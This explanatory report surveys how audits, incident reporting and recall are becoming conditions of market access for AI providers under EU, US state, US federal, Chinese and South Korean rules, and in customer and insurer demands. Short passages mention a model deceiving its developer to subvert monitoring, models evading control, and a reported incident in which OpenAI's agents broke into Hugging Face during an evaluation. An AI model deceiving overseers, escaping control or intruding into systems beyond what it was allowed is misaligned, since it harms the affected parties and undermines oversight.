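# Independent safety audits, incident reporting and recall as conditions of market access for AI providers

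## What are audits, incident reports and recalls, and when do they become a condition of market access?

In an audit, an outside body examines an organisation against stated criteria, using material that the public cannot see, and writes a report. An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. A recall takes back, disables or repairs a product that customers already have. Accountants, airlines and carmakers have had these duties for decades. Governments are now extending them to AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or systems and offer them to others. Such a duty is a market access condition when a provider must meet it to sell lawfully or, in practice, to find buyers or insurance.

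### The three duties, and what they become for AI

For more than 90 years, US law has required companies on the country's stock exchanges to disclose independently audited accounts, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The audit firm examines the company's records and internal controls, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. It judges the accounts against a shared set of accounting rules. The PCAOB, which Congress set up to supervise auditors, registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them.

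AI has had neither in comparable form. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues were still calling for both in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define an audit of an AI developer as verifying the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep access to non-public information. An external evaluation, in which outsiders test a model's capabilities or safeguards, is narrower. It may show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack without showing how well the company guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) or how it uses the model internally.

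Timing matters more in AI audits than in financial ones, because a balance sheet only has to describe a company on one date. An AI provider keeps changing the model and the software around it after the auditor has left, and users change what they do with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when the conditions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance in depth, return after a new release or a serious incident, and leave the fast-changing parts to automatic monitoring.

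The best-known incident reports are in aviation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, of any accident, meaning one that involves death, serious injury or substantial damage. The operator must also immediately report certain "serious incidents", many of which hurt nobody, such as a flight control malfunction, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, a landing on a taxiway, or a collision warning that the crew had to obey to avert a substantial risk. It must preserve the recorders and all related records until the investigators take or release them. Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, can reveal faults while there is still time to repair them.

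Aviation regulators can list dangerous malfunctions because long experience has shown how aircraft fail. General AI models are new, and lawmakers have defined reportable events mainly by harm that has already happened. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, which lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Neither definition therefore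 has a counterpart for most of what a pilot would report as a near miss.

The car recall comes closest to a duty of repair. When a safety defect is found, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, as well as owners, dealers and distributors, and must fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA then monitors the repair campaign. Manufacturers start many recalls themselves, while others follow an investigation or a court order. Either way, the manufacturer must file a public report describing the defect, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*. The duty also covers software defects, which NHTSA treats in the same way as mechanical ones.

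Robotaxi recalls show what a recall of AI software can look like. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, announced two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after vehicles entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An earlier Waymo recall, in December 2025, concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. By Waymo's account, it had finished installing the corrective software on 17 November, before the recall. No vehicles had to return to a garage, and the recall served largely to put the fault and the fix on record, which gave the regulator, NHTSA, something to check. According to The Machine Record's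 *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency began asking in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents had occurred after the installation date.

The EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. When a model runs on the provider's own servers and customers use it online, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because switching the model off stops both new supply and existing use. The provider can also roll back the model, replacing the current version with an earlier one. None of these measures affects downloaded copies of a model whose weights the provider has released.

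### Four strengths of condition

The same duty can bind a provider tightly or hardly at all, depending on what happens if the provider ignores it.

Under *prior permission*, the strictest arrangement, nobody may sell a product until an authority, or a body acting under its rules, has approved it. US pesticide regulation works roughly like this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulators evaluate toxicity studies and can grant conditional registrations and emergency exemptions. The EU AI Act has a related process for AI systems in high-risk uses, called a "conformity assessment", which demonstrates whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Neither the EU nor California requires a regulator's approval before a general-purpose model is released.

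A *legal duty on those who sell* lets a provider launch without permission but imposes obligations when it does, enforced by fines or removal from the market. Car recalls are one example. Another is the Californian rule that a developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model, which requires publication but not official approval. How closely such a duty resembles a real barrier depends on the sanction. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for staff of AI companies, gives the maximum civil penalty under the Californian law as one million dollars per violation. The penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company could pay that and keep selling, but not if the regulator had the power to order the product off the market.

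Legal duties can also have effects outside the territory of the government that imposes them. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' similar laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same systems in those states and everywhere else.

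A *demand by customers or insurers* is not required by statute. The provider may lawfully refuse it, but then loses the contract or the cover. Financial audits partly began this way. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2021), an industry body with an interest in this account, investors wanted an independent check on what managers told them, and many companies had their accounts audited before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required certain companies to provide audited statements in order to offer and trade securities publicly. Brundage and colleagues hope for something similar in AI. Buyers could rely on a shared assessment instead of each investigating a model themselves, and insurers, some of which exclude AI-related harm altogether, would have data for pricing it. A market demand has more force when the provider has fewer alternatives. A provider that refuses one cautious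 customer loses one sale, but a requirement shared by every large insurer could shut it out of whole industries.

A *voluntary promise* is the weakest of the four. A company announces that it will test its models or admit outside assessors, but it can later revise or drop the promise. Doing so mainly harms its reputation.

Duties can move along this scale. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the California statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. The clearest example is the frontier AI framework, a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Several companies had already written one voluntarily. Large developers in California must now have one, and Kodama and Chen point out that its commitments are legally binding on the developer.

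The EU's Code of Practice falls partly into two of the categories. It sets out detailed measures that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. It can also expect more requests for information from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

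### Who is regulated

Several companies can be involved in one AI product. Suppose a laboratory trains a general model, a software firm builds a contract-checking tool on it, and a law firm uses the tool. Under the EU AI Act, the laboratory is the provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, specifically a "downstream provider", because it integrates a model into its product. The law firm is the "deployer", which means anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

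American usage differs from the EU's, which causes confusion. The state laws call the laboratory a "developer", and California's uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party, so the laboratory is the one that deploys. In EU law, the deployer is the customer at the end of the supply chain.

The developer bears the heaviest safety duties for general models, and Brundage and colleagues explain why this makes sense for audits. The developer controls the model's basic capabilities and behaviour, so an improvement there carries over to every product built on it. They argue that an audit of a software firm that builds on the model would be fully credible only if the model had also been audited. Incident reporting is more awkward because harm tends to appear downstream. When a law firm notices a faulty contract, for example, the developer may never hear of it. Signatories of the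 Code of Practice must therefore tell deployers and users how to report incidents to them.

These duties apply only to some laboratories. In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A large frontier developer is one whose group also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

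The EU starts from a broader class, the general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many downstream products. The extra safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold may contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

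Computing power is a proxy for danger, which is what lawmakers care about. Bommasani and colleagues say its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and so knows early which rules will apply. Test results are available only once the model exists, and evidence of its impact only after release. However, outsiders may be unable to verify the figure without some way to monitor a developer's computers. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by defining frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition tracks capability more directly, but a developer would find it harder to predict whether its next model will meet it.

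### How the idea reached AI

AI companies first took on duties of this kind voluntarily. In 2023 the Biden administration and the G7 group of large economies secured commitments on safety and transparency, and more companies made pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The EU passed its AI Act the same year. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on frontier models, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The working group they led published the California report in June 2025.

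Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill but argued for "trust but verify", an approach in which developers disclose more about their models and outsiders can check the disclosures. They supported third-party risk assessment because thousands of people are willing to test models, and these people have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff and no commercial ties to the developer. Companies' terms of service often discourage this testing, since researchers who expose flaws risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The group therefore favoured a safe harbour, which would legally protect testing in the public interest. The assessment they described is wider and looser than an audit, as it includes any independent researcher who tests a public model.

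Their second main proposal was adverse event reporting, a term from medicine for systematically collecting reports of harm after a product's release. They advised the state to begin with a small, tightly defined set of harms and widen it as evidence came in, because overly broad criteria elsewhere had made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. Developers would have to report and users could choose to, and the reports would go to agencies with expertise in the relevant field. The group acknowledged that compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines, and that one US agency's scheme for cyber incidents may cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they thought the benefits were likely to be far greater. They also suggested that a developer which tests enough before release, and publishes a summary, might be exempt from mandatory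 reporting. This conflicts with the purpose of reporting, which is to catch problems nobody foresaw, because testing before release is likely to miss those problems.

California's legislature cited the report when it passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, but the law adopts the report's proposal on incident reporting more fully than its proposal on outside assessment. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and members of the public may do so. The law does not require outside assessment, but a large developer must disclose how it uses third parties and how far they took part in assessing a new model. Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit requirement takes effect in 2028.

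## Which governments require them, and what happens to a provider that does not comply?

As of December 2026, the European Union and California have binding safety rules in force for developers of the most capable general models. Similar rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, while China vets many public AI services before release. Neither the EU nor any of the three states imposes all three duties (audits, incident reporting and recall) on these developers. Illinois will require audits and incident reports but not recall. EU law requires incident reports and lets the Commission order a model off the market, but it does not require company audits. Sanctions range from fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU to no set penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment to the White House.

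### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. A fine can now reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The maximum fine rises with turnover, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, 600 times the Californian maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power none of the three state laws provides.

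The rules for high-risk AI systems, including the conformity assessment, take effect later. They cover uses such as ranking job applicants, and AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force by late July 2026, postponed these rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for uses such as ranking job applicants now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because it was difficult to produce the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

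Many systems will remain exempt after the new dates. If a recruitment tool reaches the market before December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid substantial changes afterwards, even ones that would make the system safer. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the tests for whether AI inside a product is high-risk. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

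The Omnibus delayed these duties but gave the AI Office more to supervise. Orrick explains that the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general model, such as a chatbot from the laboratory that trained the model. The Office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. It will receive these providers' reports of serious incidents and, with some exceptions, be responsible for their conformity assessments. The amendments clarify its powers to inspect companies remotely and on site.

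It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff for this. The Commission planned for about 140 when it set up the Office in 2024, and reported more than 125 in 2025. Those totals include staff working on research, industrial policy and international relations, and only one of the Office's units specialises in AI safety. The Office can now reclaim its costs from a provider once it has established a breach, but it needs staff to establish the breach.

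### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026 and has two tiers. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must produce transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also have a frontier AI framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

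"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning, which New York and Illinois share. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside the definition. The three laws therefore regulate the largest developers to guard against rare, extreme events, and leave everyday harms to other laws.

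New York's RAISE Act began as a much stricter proposal. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted large developers to hire outside auditors to verify their compliance and to report every year to the attorney general. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an amendment removed the audit clause before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated her own changes. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law, then agreed with Bores on a version close to California's. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The new version also excludes "distilled" models, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

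Hochul's changes also removed a ban on releasing any model that the developer itself had found would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California and Illinois have no such ban either. In all three states, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment but may release the model whatever the assessment shows, unless its own framework forbids the release. How strict the rule is therefore depends largely on what the developer chose to write in its framework.

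The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets that date in place of the original start, 90 days after enactment. The start date has caused some confusion because Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026).

Illinois adopted the audit duty that New York had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day. Other parts, including whistleblower protection, apply from 1 January 2027, and the act sets no later date for incident reporting. Developers can be fined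 for violations, including failure to have an audit, and the fines match New York's.

The audit duty met little resistance in the legislature. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May 2026, with sponsors from both parties. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the measure, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. They may have approved partly because it adds little for companies that already publish frameworks to satisfy California. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and much of the act requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July, despite what Levi and colleagues describe as strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws that regulate AI developers.

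From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is formally the clearest market access condition in American AI law, but it is closer to a company registration than a licence. The statement covers the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and includes nothing about whether the model is safe. The office receiving it can refuse an incomplete form, but neither act provides for it to reject a dangerous model. The penalty for operating without a filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. The daily penalties add up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company to which the rule applies.

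A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois, but the civil penalties in all three states' acts apply only to large frontier developers. A young company with a very capable model and little revenue could therefore ignore the reporting duty without facing a fine under these acts. There may be few such companies, since training above the threshold is expensive, but a well-funded newcomer could be one.

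The three states have also given the work to different bodies. California chose its emergency services office and Illinois its emergency management agency, while New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers in New York and Illinois will share the cost of running the scheme, so the regulator's budget need not depend entirely on the legislature. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState. New York's office also has general power to make rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. As of March 2026, the office had no name, according to Davis Polk.

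California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer in the state's law. Only the legislature can change them, so a threshold that the department considers outdated could stay in force for some time.

### A lawsuit under older laws

A state can also act against an AI developer under laws that could apply to almost any business, without relying on the penalties in its AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California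 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The civil penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would bring the total to SB 53's million dollars. The other demands could cost OpenAI much more. Bonta wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, return money it improperly obtained, and obey court orders to change its practices. A court order to change its practices could restrict how OpenAI tests or develops its models, and would in effect create a market access condition for one company.

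The suit also gives voluntary promises more legal weight than they seem to have. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company may be free to promise nothing, but it can face a deception claim if it makes a promise and misleads the public about keeping it. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack. The court has yet to decide whether either general law covers OpenAI's conduct. If one does, a developer could comply with every reporting rule in SB 53 and still face much larger liabilities in California.

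### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The federal government has no comparable statute for frontier developers. It made two voluntary arrangements with them in 2026, one for testing models before release and one for company safeguards.

President Trump ordered officials in June to develop the testing framework, and AI companies agreed to it at a White House meeting on 4 August. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The government reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, which leaves little time to redesign one if reviewers find a serious problem. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who had access to it and limits on its use by the company's own staff. The limits on staff use would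 go further than the state laws, which require developers to assess the risks of using unreleased models internally but do not restrict that use.

The administration did not publish the framework. Nolan's account is based on press reports and people familiar with the discussions, who said the framework covered closed models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. One of them said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, and the tests used to make that decision may be classified.

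People who wanted more regulation and people who wanted less both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret, and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Smaller laboratories worried that if customers start to prefer models that the government has reviewed, a developer outside the scheme could lose business without having broken any rule. That risk applies especially to developers that release their models' weights, because the framework appears to exclude such models.

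Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a published test for whether a model can help build a weapon could assist an attacker or let developers train models to pass it. That reasoning hardly applies to the list of companies with early access or to the general criteria for choosing models. The states make a similar distinction by exempting individual incident reports from public records laws, while the rules for filing them are public.

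The second arrangement is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. The administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, later met the companies to agree on a timetable, which the White House published on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

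The voluntary accord's first deadline falls a year and a day before Illinois's binding audit duty begins, but Stan points out that the accord doesn't say when auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the last day, and the published timetable sets no penalty for missing it. Illinois, by contrast, bars financial ties between developer and auditor and requires the developer to publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. The accord could still lead companies to start preparing for audits earlier, and those that have already hired an auditor and organised their records will find it easier to comply in 2028.

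### One national regime or binding state rules?

The federal government has tried to discourage states from making their own rules. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the president told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" and warned against 50 discordant state standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order's measures include possible lawsuits against states. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must comply with state laws unless Congress overrides them by statute or a court strikes them down for conflicting with federal law or the Constitution.

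New York's lawmakers prepared for a legal challenge by limiting their act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState suggests this limit could help against a claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade. California's law has no equivalent provision.

Supporters of a single national regime can point to real problems with the present arrangement. A developer in all three states must deal with three agencies, and must report a critical safety incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours but to California within 15 days. It must prepare for an audit in only one of them. Such differences will accumulate as more states legislate. National security agencies also have knowledge that a state emergency office lacks, such as classified information about weapons and foreign cyberattacks,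 and can better judge whether a model would help an attacker. A voluntary framework is easier to revise than a statute as the technology changes. Companies may also share more with officials who cannot fine them.

The three states' laws share almost all their definitions and core duties, which for now weakens the argument that developers will face conflicting state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine judge that the harmonisation was intentional. A developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline and undergoes the Illinois audit will have covered most of what the other two states require. Later states could still adopt different rules.

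The first argument for binding state rules is that there is no federal law. The Daily Herald reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, and blamed special interests that profit from the lack of regulation. State laws also apply to every developer that meets the definition, whereas an accord binds only its signatories, and only for as long as they wish. The federal testing framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, including those from Chinese laboratories that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most. The state definitions have no such exception, although a foreign company with low revenue would escape the penalties.

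State officials can overstate how much their laws compel, because the fines are small. The laws probably have more practical effect through the frameworks that companies publish, since prosecutors, auditors and the public can compare a company's conduct with its framework. A voluntary scheme could achieve part of this if its terms and results were public, but the testing framework's terms and results are not.

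Much of the dispute confuses whether the rules should be national or local with whether they should be binding or voluntary. A binding national law would answer both Pritzker's complaint and the complaint about conflicting state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would place oversight of frontier AI in a federal framework under civilian leadership. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, rather than inside the national security apparatus, Nolan reported. A federal statute could replace state laws or set a minimum that states may exceed, and that choice could decide whether Illinois's audit requirement survives.

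Officials in California and New York may let a developer follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer that follows a suitable federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, but that standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Davis Polk noted in 2026 that no federal incident reporting standard existed. The dated commitments under the September accord do not include incident reporting, so they would not meet the Illinois test on their own.

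### China, South Korea and other countries

China comes closest to requiring prior permission for general AI services. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, providers of public chatbots do this before launch. If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service. The power to keep a product off the market is stronger than anything in the American state laws, but the assessment focuses heavily on illegal or politically unacceptable content, so a model could pass and still be able to assist with a cyberattack. China's experience shows that a government can make registration a condition of release for a whole class of AI services,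 but it offers less evidence about whether prior permission would prevent the catastrophic risks that concern California.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of very large AI systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to maintain arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government set the main computing threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American states. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The science ministry can also investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them, which matters more to a large company than the fine.

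Binding rules remain the exception worldwide. Researchers who mapped AI governance in twenty jurisdictions in August 2026 classed only 22% of the provisions as binding. They found 27 provisions on incident reporting and confirmed 78 absences. Since the absences outnumber the jurisdictions, the researchers must have counted at a finer level than whole countries, so we cannot tell from these figures how many governments lack a reporting duty. A count of provisions also does not measure their force, since one article of the AI Act, backed by a fine of 3% of turnover, may change a provider's behaviour more than a dozen guidelines. The mapping does support the narrower conclusion that providers will mostly find recommendations outside the EU, China and a few American states.

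The table sets out the position in December 2026. The strength of each condition follows the scale from prior permission down to voluntary promise.

| Jurisdiction | Which of the three duties | Whom it covers | Start date | Penalty | Strength of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Incident reports; Commission can order withdrawal or recall; no company audit | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Legal duty on those who sell |
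| EU, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, incident reports, withdrawal and recall | Mainly providers of AI systems in high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Generally up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Assessment before sale, in many cases by the provider itself |
| California (SB 53) | Incident reports | Frontier developers; penalties only for large ones | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Legal duty on those who sell |
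| New York (RAISE Act) | Incident reports | Frontier developers; penalties only for large ones | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Legal duty, plus a filing before operating |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Incident reports and annual independent audit | Incident reports: frontier developers; audits and penalties: large ones only | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Legal duty, plus a filing before operating |
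| US federal, testing framework | None of the three; government testing before release | Developers that choose to submit a closed model | August 2026 | None known | Voluntary promise |
| US federal, September accord | External auditor | Six signatory companies | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; internal standards by 31 January 2027 | None set | Voluntary promise |
| China (Interim Measures) | Security assessment and registration; authorities can suspend a service | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | August 2023 | Warning, order to correct, suspension | Prior permission in practice |
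| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Arrangements for responding to incidents; ministry can order corrections | For safety duties, developers of systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year | Legal duty on those who sell |

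## Do customers, insurers and government buyers ask for them as well?

They do, to some extent. Business customers ask AI providers for outside evidence of security and sound management, and the leading providers hold certificates that they can show. US insurers have new forms for excluding AI-related claims, and a few specialist insurers sell cover to companies that let outsiders test their systems. Many government agencies cannot use an online service until it has passed a security review. Much less of this demand concerns how a model behaves. Predictions that providers will lose business without such evidence come mostly from firms that sell audits, certificates or insurance.

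### What business customers can ask to see

Corporate software buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report. For this report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The criteria cover five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a Type 2 examination of its business products in the first four. It does not list processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately and is the category closest to whether customers get correct results.

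ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, as Anda Bologa explains in an article for CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. Private certification bodies audit companies against the standard.

Most large providers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its scope varies. OpenAI's management system covers its consumer and business products and its models. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google's cloud platform, its office software and the Gemini app, whereas the certificate in Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained a certificate for four services in 2024 and passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings. Anthropic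 (2025) announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its system. The company also lists SOC 2 reports for its commercial products.

A certified management system is weak evidence of how a model behaves, because the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud. Suppose two companies test their chatbots for dangerous medical advice and find that one gives a bad answer once in a thousand times and the other once in twenty. Both companies could release their chatbots and hold the certificate if they assessed the risk, recorded the decision and followed their own procedures.

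The scope of these audits also limits what they can show. On 28 July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed its API (the interface through which developers use its models) as covered by SOC 2 and two security and privacy standards. The listed audits concern products that customers buy, so the listing is compatible with an incident that same month in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

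It is unclear how many customers would refuse a provider without these documents. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says corporate buyers increasingly consider AI governance when they evaluate vendors, but it gives no figures, and Schellman sells the audits. The spread of certificates is indirect evidence of demand, since companies have little reason to pay for audits that no customer values. Bologa warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost. Requiring a certificate could therefore exclude a small company's safe product more easily than a large company's risky one.

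### The new insurance exclusions

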